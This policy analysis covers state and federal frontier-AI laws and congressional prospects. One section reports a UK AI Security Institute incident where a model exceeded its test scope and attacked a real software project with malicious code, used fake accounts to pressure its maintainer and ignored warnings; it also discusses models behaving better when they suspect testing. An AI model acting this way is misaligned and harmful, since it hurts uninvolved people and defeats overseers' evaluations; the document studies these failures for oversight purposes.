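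Illinois's audit is a "first", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Like the yearly audit in the July FRONTIER Act, it checks compliance and doesn't require anyone to test Heron. Illinois does not license the auditors. The maximum fine for a first violation is only 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that must be audited.

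### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November review of California's approach for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. In the year after the law passed, there were documented cases of models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without authorization, risks that had previously been hypothetical.

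Checking is the less developed part of California's law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that automates its own development. They call the law a "critical first step" and expect others to follow.

The law's definition of an incident helps explain the concern about reporting. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If Heron broke into another company's database and nobody was hurt, Tamarack would probably have nothing to report to California, unless Heron had also deceived Tamarack in a way that showed a much higher catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement and gives companies 72 hours to report, so its incident rules are stricter than those in the California law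 it would displace.

The public still can't judge how well SB 53 works. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 1, 2027, and the summary will be anonymized and aggregated. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by the same date whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

### Floors, ceilings and the December 2025 executive order

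Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute prevails over conflicting state law, but Congress can choose how much room to leave the states. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, because states may set a higher one. Radiation safety at nuclear plants is closer to a ceiling, because states may not add stricter rules of their own. Even a ceiling can leave states some power. In 1983, the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but it let California block new plants on economic grounds.

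Opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them with almost no federal rules in their place. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

In December 2025, Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. It also put some states' federal broadband money at risk.

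The order cannot repeal a state law. To overturn SB 53, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The department could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork from other states. A free speech argument might do better, because SB 53 compels companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content.

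In August, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still described it as unclear whether challenges would be brought under the order. States have continued to legislate. Alston & Bird notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. Illinois enacted its own law in July.

The administration has had more success pressuring legislators in a Republican state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed a frontier AI bill that died in the state Senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator. For now, the order can discourage new state laws and lead to lawsuits against existing ones, but companies must still obey SB 53 and, from January, the other two.

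### From a ceiling to a floor in six months

The June 2026 draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. States could still have regulated what happens once a model is in use, and people could still have sued under ordinary product liability law.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, meaning that similar duties would apply nationwide and state attorneys general could help enforce them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Either way, Illinois would have lost the power to strengthen its audit. ARI's Brad Carson told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling".

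The word "development" would also have made it unclear which state laws were preempted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, but one that required changes to a chatbot's training might not have. Many state laws contain both kinds of provisions.

The July FRONTIER Act solved most of that problem by naming three subjects on which states could impose no "new substantive obligations": transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The July clause was harsher in one respect, because it would have lasted until Congress changed the law, whereas the June draft's limits on states would have expired three years after enactment.

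It is not clear what "new" means in that clause. It could mean duties that a state adopts after the act passes, in which case Illinois could keep its existing audit requirement but not add to it, or it could mean any duty beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said the clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which supports the second reading. The U.S. House of Representatives text also bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. Still, a court would start from the text, and a company facing an Illinois audit would have good reason to sue.

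On the second reading, the July bill would remove some state duties without replacing them. For example, Illinois would require an audit for a company that trains a frontier model, earns $600 million a year, and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. Under the July bill, Illinois could no longer require that audit, and the company would not need a federal one because the federal audit duty starts at $1 billion of development spending.

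The bill would also have left a gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones. If it had become law on July 1, 2027, its ban on state duties would have applied at once, up to a year before large developers needed a federal framework or an auditor. California's framework duty would have lapsed for up to a year, and Illinois's first audits, due from January 2028, would never have started. This seems to be an oversight, and the sponsors could have fixed it by delaying preemption on each subject until the federal duty began.

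The clause bars a state from requiring an audit of Heron, but oddly, it doesn't mention the harsher step of banning the sale of any model that can solve more than half of a set of hacking tasks. Illinois could argue that it was free to pass such a ban. A court might answer that the ban would interfere with the federal scheme, but Illinois would have a respectable case based on the text.

Trahan's November revision replaces the ceiling on state laws with a federal floor, so stronger state laws stay in force. The SAFE AI Act also keeps stronger state laws in force, and Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act does too.

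### One model under six sets of rules

Suppose Illinois passes a stricter law after seeing Heron's score of 58. Before a large developer can offer a new model in the state, an outside evaluator must run hacking tests on it, and the developer must publish the result. Tamarack has just passed its federal compliance audit and sees no reason to pay for the Illinois test.

| Federal law in force | Must Tamarack take the Illinois test? |
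|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| June 2026 draft | Probably not, for three years |
| July FRONTIER Act | No, unless Congress changes the law |
| November revision | Yes, if the Illinois rule counts as stronger |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, even if the federal government has approved Heron |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, in addition to the federal government's own test |

Under the June draft, Illinois would argue that its rule concerns the offering of a model, which states could still regulate. Tamarack would answer that a test before release is part of development. Tamarack has the better argument, because the rule affects Heron before anyone in Illinois can use it. The July bill would settle the dispute in Tamarack's favor, because the subjects it bars states from regulating include outside evaluation related to catastrophic risk. In return, Illinois's attorney general could opt in to receive Tamarack's federal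 reports and could sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million a day, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation under Illinois's own law.

If federal law sets a floor, the dispute becomes which state rules count as "stronger". The Illinois test clearly adds a requirement, because it examines the model, while the federal audit examines the company's compliance. A state rule requiring a second compliance audit, by an auditor Tamarack chose, would be harder to classify. If the government assigned the auditor under federal law, Tamarack could argue that the state audit was weaker and merely duplicated the federal one. The final bills should specify who decides such questions, or courts will decide them one state at a time.

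The MONITOR Act raises the sharpest conflict with state law. If federal officials approved Heron for release, Tamarack would argue that Illinois was overruling them by enforcing its own requirements. Courts sometimes strike down a state law that obstructs a federal program even if Congress never mentioned state law, so Schiff's bill needs to state explicitly that federal approval does not exempt a model from state requirements.

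### The patchwork argument and the states' reply

Supporters of a ceiling argue that 50 different laws would be expensive to follow and would slow American companies down. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office promised that the July bill would prevent such a patchwork with a uniform standard, and the December order is based on the same objection. Some in the industry also want the uniform standard to be less strict. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the June draft but told Roll Call that its auditing regime was "aggressive".

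The argument is stronger for testing than for paperwork. Tamarack can post a single framework that covers every state. But if 20 states each required a three-week test by a different evaluator, Tamarack would have to run the tests one after another for 60 weeks, or give 20 teams access to Heron at the same time. Some of those teams would want a version without safeguards, and each team would give a thief another chance to steal it. Tamarack also sells one Heron nationwide, so a delay in Illinois would tend to delay Heron everywhere unless the company was willing to skip the state. One can fairly question whether Illinois, with about 4 percent of the population, should set the timetable for Texas.

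The states reply that no such patchwork exists. New York and Illinois copied most of California's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together amount to a "de facto national compliance standard". Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators put the three states' combined share of the American AI market at about 40 percent, a share few large developers could give up. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also center on published safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

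Where the three laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest. If Tamarack reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. If another law forbade Tamarack to publish information that California requires in a report, SB 53 would let the company redact it.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said somebody had to act. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," he said before signing SB 315, according to the Daily Herald, and he blamed special interests for their failure to do so. The timing partly supports him, since California's law has been in force for most of 2026, while no federal bill could take effect before 2027 and most federal duties would start later.

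States are less willing to accept differing AI rules within their own borders than among states. California's SB 53, for example, bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. State lawmakers evidently saw the value of a single standard, provided they could write it.

SB 53 also contains the most promising compromise. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Tamarack would then follow one set of reporting requirements, and breaking the federal rule would also violate California law. California can end the arrangement if the federal rule later becomes too weak.

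Congress could extend this to audits and tests. Illinois would have to accept a federal audit that covered the same subjects as its own, and could require extra work only on subjects the federal audit left out. That would remove most of the duplication the industry complains about while letting states respond to dangers the federal government had missed. It would not stop 20 states from each adding a different test. If they did, Congress would have a much better reason to impose a ceiling than it has now, and would also know by then whether the federal audits were any good.

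## A government test in practice: the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026

Even Illinois, which has gone further than any other state, does not require outside testing of frontier models. The best example of what such a test can find, and what can go wrong with it, is from Britain. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was measuring how well several models could hack when one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project.

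### The institute and its access

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 and runs it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It gets about £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's budget, and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Raconteur reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymized models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviors, and that every model's safeguards could be bypassed in at least one way.

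No British law requires developers to give the institute access to their models, but the access they give is unusually good. The institute can turn off the filters that block misuse, and in its later investigation it read the models' full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would attack outsiders during a simulated hacking exercise. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute cannot block a release, but under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would have had to decide whether that result justified blocking Astra.

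### What happened in July

The July test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to find a hidden piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. To find the most each model could do, they turned off the developers' filters and left internet access on for downloading tools. They did not tell the models to leave outside systems alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

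On July 28 the security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They then found that models had acted against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs, starting on July 25. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a public software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. An outside developer recognized the code as malicious and the maintainer refused it, but Mythos 5 kept trying until the run ended. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on "human vigilance".

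Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, though the institute's mistakes contributed to its misbehavior. In some runs, the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route anyway in seven of ten such runs. The faulty instructions only partly explain this behavior, because the model also misbehaved in some runs where the exercise was solvable as written.

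### Replaying the attack

The institute and Anthropic published separate assessments on October 23. Both replayed the incident to see what would have made the model stop.

During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the malicious code was added, edited it, and let the model continue. Another AI system simulated responses from the outside world, so nothing the model did could reach a real person.

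The edits added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 replays. Yet once the summary contained about four of them, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still went ahead in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

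Anthropic's replays started at different points in the attack. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of them, but in only 13 percent when researchers inserted a thought about the risk to real people into its earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own only 2 percent of the time, which rose to 5 percent when it had evidence that the developers were real.

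So the same warning worked far better before the attack than during it. An evaluator who tested Heron only on short tasks, or only asked it what it would do, could easily miss behavior like this. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for assessments should therefore include long, difficult tasks, though these cost more to run and take longer to review.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the exercise's designers had invented the maintainer, although many real programmers keep such files. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports the institute's caution that this reasoning may have justified the attack without causing it.

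To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the institute built 100 other simulated hacking exercises and gave them to eight models. The middle column shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column shows how often it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
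|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Models can score low for different reasons. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, the main reason in their chain of thought was a practical obstacle. The other five mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a more capable version might overcome the obstacles.

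### What the developer had missed

In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5's behavior in Anthropic's own tests was "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. In the institute's exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. This comparison may somewhat overstate the difference, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have behaved worse with more memory. But the gap is large, and Anthropic's June description gave no indication of it.

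A general assessment combines many kinds of behavior, and a model can be normal on most of them and alarming on one. Anthropic was therefore not necessarily careless or dishonest, but this is a good reason to have a second team run different tests. An auditor who checked Anthropic's conduct against its safety framework would have read the June assessment and had no reason to doubt it.

Anthropic also deserves some credit for its own discoveries. On July 30, before the institute published anything, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed three other incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. By September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures. Developers rarely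 revise a published risk rating upward, and this revision was based on observed model behavior.

The strongest objection to reading much into the July test is that its conditions were artificial. Radar Digital reports Anthropic's view that the protections on its commercial products would have flagged the behavior. That may well be right for ordinary customers, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that the invited organizations that use Mythos 5 get it without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. A developer's own engineers may also work with fewer safeguards than the public gets, and the SAFE AI Act's drafters most want testers to examine this internal use.

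When the institute tested Mythos 5 in July, the model had been in use since June. A rule requiring tests before release, like the MONITOR Act's, would have helped only if those tests had included something like the July exercise. Evaluators keep inventing better tests, so a law should also let them retest models already on the market.

### When the test itself is the danger

A maintainer who had never heard of the UK AI Security Institute had to stop an attack that its test had made possible. The institute now requires staff to justify giving a model internet access, and it is building monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen. It is also adding checks that each exercise has a permitted solution. Congress or the Commerce Department could make these measures a condition of an IVO's license. The July FRONTIER Act lets a company impose security rules on its IVO, but those rules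 protect the company's secrets, not bystanders.

The bills are also unclear about who pays if a test does harm. The Record reported in August that the recent incidents had raised questions about liability. Suppose an evaluator turns off Heron's safeguards, leaves the internet open, and Heron wipes a payroll company's records. Under the SAFE AI Act, Tamarack could be liable for its model's unintended act, although the evaluator chose the conditions. If the evaluator is a federal employee, the payroll company could try to sue the government, but federal law bars claims over discretionary judgments, and the decision to allow internet access might count as one. If the evaluator works for an IVO, the July FRONTIER Act's broad limits on lawsuits might protect the IVO, because the payroll company lost money and nobody was hurt.

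It would be simpler and fairer to make whoever controls the test environment pay for the damage, and to require private testers to carry insurance. This would give the party that can disconnect the cable the strongest reason to do so.

Testers should also have to report their own incidents. The institute voluntarily published its first account on August 4, a week after it discovered the attack. The 72-hour reporting deadline in the July FRONTIER Act applies to developers, so an IVO in the same position could leave the report to Tamarack, which might not know about the incident.

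To contain its test of Astra, the institute simulated everything, but Astra usually detected the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main replay results because they could not be confident that it would behave the same way in a real exercise.

### Models that recognize tests

A test can exaggerate the danger a model poses if the model thinks its surroundings are fake and attacks a target that it would have left alone in reality. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual when it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

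The second kind makes it hard to explain why newer models did so well. In only 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, whereas the institute cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test. Both explanations could be true, and the published numbers are not enough to separate their effects.

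A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose Heron never attacks when it suspects a test. Then

attack rate in the test = share of runs without suspicion × attack rate when unsuspecting

If Heron suspects a test in 95 percent of runs, and attacks in 0.5 percent of all runs but only when it does not suspect a test, then it attacks in 0.5 percent ÷ 0.05 = 10 percent of the runs where it has no suspicion. In real work that rarely arouses suspicion, Heron would attack in about one task in ten, while the evaluator would have reported one in 200.

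Models have been able to tell tests from real use since at least 2025, when Joe Needham and colleagues showed them 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

Anthropic has since tried to measure whether the recognition affects what a model does. It looks for signs inside the model, so it can catch suspicions that never appear in the chain of thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains, fairly, that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changed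 the model's behavior, or in which direction. Outsiders would need that estimate to correct the test results.

An IVO could at least report results separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion. It would need the full chain of thought to do so, and preferably internal measurements like Anthropic's, so the rules on access should mention both. The correction would be rough because the two groups of runs may differ in other ways.

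A better check would be to read logs of Heron's ordinary work inside Tamarack, which avoid this problem provided Heron doesn't mistake that work for a test. Searching logs on a large scale is feasible. After its own incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An IVO should use a different model, since Claude may miss the same problems as the models it is checking. The more often models recognize tests, the more important it is to audit real use alongside an evaluation.

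### Are there enough evaluators?

The best-known independent evaluator in the United States is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It had a few dozen staff in 2025, and its largest announced grant was $17 million in 2024. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In 2025 METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before release and four with GPT-5. It negotiated eight weeks for its review of Anthropic's incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

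The others are mostly smaller or more specialized. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, builds tools for studying how models behave, and doesn't always need a company's permission to study them. Järviniemi and colleagues cite its September report on traces of rogue agents that it found on a public website-scanning service. SecureBio, in Massachusetts, focuses on biology. RAND is much larger, but most of its researchers work on other things. Irregular, a security company with Israeli founders, tests models' hacking skills and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Apollo Research, which started in London, specializes in studying deceptive behavior by models. Outside evaluators generally have less access than the British institute had in July, and get little technical information from the developer.

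The July FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports would be too infrequent to keep up with new models. Between June and mid-November 2026, Anthropic alone released Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. An IVO that visited every six months could have to assess five models at once, most of them already superseded.

Suppose the act covers five companies and each brings out ten models a year. Each model gets four weeks with three teams of five people, one each for hacking, biology and uncontrolled behavior. Each six-monthly assessment of a company takes another ten people eight weeks:

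models: 50 × 15 people × 4 weeks = 3,000 person-weeks
companies: 10 × 10 people × 8 weeks = 800 person-weeks

At 46 working weeks a year, that is about 83 people. At $600,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, or $10 million per company, which would be a very small expense for the largest developers.

The British institute would have enough technical staff for this if they stopped all their other work. No independent American evaluator has nearly enough, although several together might. The July bill would allow subcontracting, so one licensed body could hire SecureBio for biology and Irregular for hacking. But those organizations would have to give up much of the research that produces new tests. Unless Congress paid verifiers from a common fund, METR would also have to decide whether it could be an IVO while refusing the companies' money.

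Serious findings also take longer to analyze than a routine schedule allows. The institute took 87 days after discovering the July attack to publish its analysis of the causes, and by then Anthropic had released a successor to Mythos 5. A verifier with a similar finding could report the basic facts within days, as the institute did, but it would need spare staff for the months of work that follow, and an estimate of 83 people leaves none.

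## The route through Congress: leaders, committees, companies and the veto

Developers don't have to accommodate those 83 evaluators unless Congress passes a law. House Democrats can pass a bill without Republican help, but it will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto it. Bills from the old Congress lapse in early January, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act won't lapse because it is still a discussion draft.

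### The contest to lead Senate Democrats

AI testing became an issue in the race for majority leader because Senator John Hickenlooper made both candidates address it. In a public letter dated November 19, he complained that the Senate was acting too slowly and described the two years before the presidential election as an "audition" for his party. He wanted the next leader to support outside evaluators and consider a ban on recursive self-improvement.

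Chris Van Hollen replied on November 22. Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen's AI Plan for Running the Senate Names Power Bills* (2026) quotes him promising legislation to require "mandatory, independent evaluation of leading AI companies' models and practices". That wording would cover running Heron through hacking tasks and reading Tamarack's logs, while the July FRONTIER Act guarantees only an examination of the company. Van Hollen also wanted developers to be liable for risks from models they never intend to release. He hoped to enact "basic safety measures" in the first 100 days, but named no penalty or agency to enforce them.

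Chuck Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda that would "hit the ground running" in January, but Schumer did not answer point by point.

Schumer won the secret ballot on December 1 by 38 votes to 12 (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Van Hollen had put AI at the center of his campaign (Popli, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, 2026), but the result is weak evidence about support for testing. The two men agree on most issues, and Van Hollen's main argument was that the party needed a new face (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Peter Welch of Vermont, one of the 12 who voted for Van Hollen, said he was responding to constituents who wanted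 change (Lee, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026).

Six days later, Schumer set out an agenda that matters more for testing. His bills for the first 100 days deal with the minimum wage, the war with Iran, Medicaid, health insurance tax credits, tariffs and stock trading by lawmakers. *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda* (Rainey, 2026) reports that AI regulation heads a separate list of more complicated bills for later in 2027. The headline of PBS News' *Schumer says Democrats will launch new majority with bills on stock trading* (2026) doesn't mention AI either. Committees may still start work in January, but Van Hollen's 100-day goal is no longer the plan.

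Schumer also expects Trump to reject some bills, such as one for a new tax system, and wants them ready for a Democratic president in 2029. He did not include AI among them, which suggests he thinks some AI bill could become law under Trump. He has just announced that he will retire in early 2029, so this Congress is his last chance to pass one.

### A new committee or the existing ones

Democrats also disagree about where to write the bill. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee on AI, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. The Senate sets up a select committee for a particular subject, with members from across the chamber. Hickenlooper took up the idea in his letter and wanted the committee to work alongside the existing ones. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee, with members from both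 the House and the Senate. He wanted it to quickly examine whether to prohibit recursive self-improvement, which is more cautious than promising a ban.

Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee too, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, according to Newsweek. That committee had nine members from each chamber and handled all legislation on atomic energy, so a bill did not have to go through several committees with different priorities. It also came to champion the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint committee on AI with the same powers could write a testing law faster than the existing committees, but a few members friendly to the AI companies could do much more damage there.

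The new committee's influence would depend mostly on whether it could send bills to the floor. The select committee on climate change that the House created in 2019 lacked that power and could only hold hearings and make recommendations. An AI committee with the same limits might produce a good report on testing in 2028. Letting it send bills to the floor would mean taking some power from existing chairs, who have waited years for their positions and have little reason to agree. Republicans could also filibuster the resolution to create it.

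In the Senate, a testing bill would most naturally go to the Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST. Its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, already favors a federal role in testing. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the committee in the outgoing Congress, has tried to loosen AI rules. In 2025 he proposed letting AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations, and he promoted the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed. If he remains the committee's senior Republican, Cantwell will probably have to seek votes from other Republicans. A select committee would not avoid this problem, because Republican leaders would choose its Republican members.

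Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, has spent years on the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which dates from 2019. It would make companies assess the automated systems they use to decide matters like who gets a job or a loan. Because companies would assess their own systems, the bill is a poor model for independent testing of Heron. But the Finance Committee writes tax law, so Wyden could claim a say over any levy on AI companies to pay for evaluators.

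In the House, the July FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, which handles interstate commerce, and to Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees NIST. Its successor will probably go to both. The SAFE AI Act depends more on CAISI, which strengthens the Science Committee's claim to jurisdiction, but its rules on developers' liability could bring in the Judiciary Committee. A levy would bring in Ways and Means, the House's tax committee. Each extra committee can delay a bill, although the Speaker can set deadlines for the others once the lead committee has finished.

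The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus can't do any of this work, because a caucus is only a group of members with a shared interest. It may still help find Republican votes. One of its three founders, Nathaniel Moran, is a Texas Republican, according to Newsweek.

Finding the right committee matters less if Schumer is determined to act. Senate rules let the majority leader put a bill on the calendar without a committee's approval, but he can also leave a popular bill there without a vote. In 2022 Schumer never held a vote on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill that the Judiciary Committee had approved by 16 votes to 6. Bot Mutiny quotes Van Hollen, who used that bill as his example of legislation that deserves a vote and wrote that "one person should not have the power to stop it".

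### The arithmetic in each chamber

Democrats have won 260 House seats, with two races still uncalled, according to Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. In the Senate they will have 56 seats, including two independents, against 44 for the Republicans, as Stevenson reports in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*. If every member votes and every Democrat votes yes, they need this much help:

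| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of about 175 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

The Senate is the harder chamber both for passing a testing bill and for overriding a veto. An override needs votes from a quarter of Senate Republicans, compared with about a sixth of House Republicans. The House could pass a bill even if 42 Democrats voted against it. In the Senate, each Democratic vote lost has to be made up with another Republican vote, and the new Democratic senators from Kansas, Mississippi and Texas may not want to be seen burdening an industry that is building data centers in their states.

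Republicans who dislike defying Trump could help by staying away. An override takes two thirds of those who vote, so if nine Republican senators were absent, Democrats would need five of the rest instead of 11:

2/3 × 91 = 60.7, so 61 votes, and 61 − 56 = 5

Absences don't help to end debate, because that takes three fifths of all senators, whether they vote or not.

Abolishing the filibuster would remove the need for 60 votes, but the president could still veto a bill. Sarah Binder, a scholar of Congress at the Brookings Institution, doubts that Democrats will abolish it. She also told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might win a dozen or more, because few senators are close to the middle. A dozen would make 68 votes, one more than needed to override a veto. If she is right, the gap between passing a testing bill and overriding a veto is smaller than it appears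 in the table.

Those Republicans would most likely want limits on state AI laws in return. The July FRONTIER Act had such limits and Republican sponsors, but Trahan's November revision has neither. Restoring the limits could win Republican support but lose Democrats who want to protect the Illinois audit and California's reporting rules.

Trump may not veto a testing bill. A White House spokeswoman told Stevenson that he was willing to work with Democrats, but she also warned about "radical left policies". He can also let a bill become law without his signature by taking no action for ten days, excluding Sundays, while Congress is in session. That would suit him, since he has called for the industry to police itself but his own task force told six companies to hire outside auditors by December 31. A bill that turned the companies' promises into legal duties would be harder for him to attack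 than one that started from scratch.

### How many Republicans have backed mandatory testing

Few Republicans have sponsored a bill that would require outside assessment or testing. Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers submit to outside assessment but doesn't quite require anyone to test a model. Celeste Maloy of Utah is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, which would require testing. Even if all four support a testing bill in the new Congress, overriding a veto would take 26 more House Republicans.

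Josh Hawley is the Senate Republican most committed to testing. In September he and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their 2025 bill would require companies to take part in federal testing before releasing a model. Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Todd Young of Indiana have sponsored only voluntary guidelines, through the VET AI Act. Even if Capito and Young accepted a requirement, they and Hawley would bring Democrats to only 59 votes, one short of the number needed to end debate.

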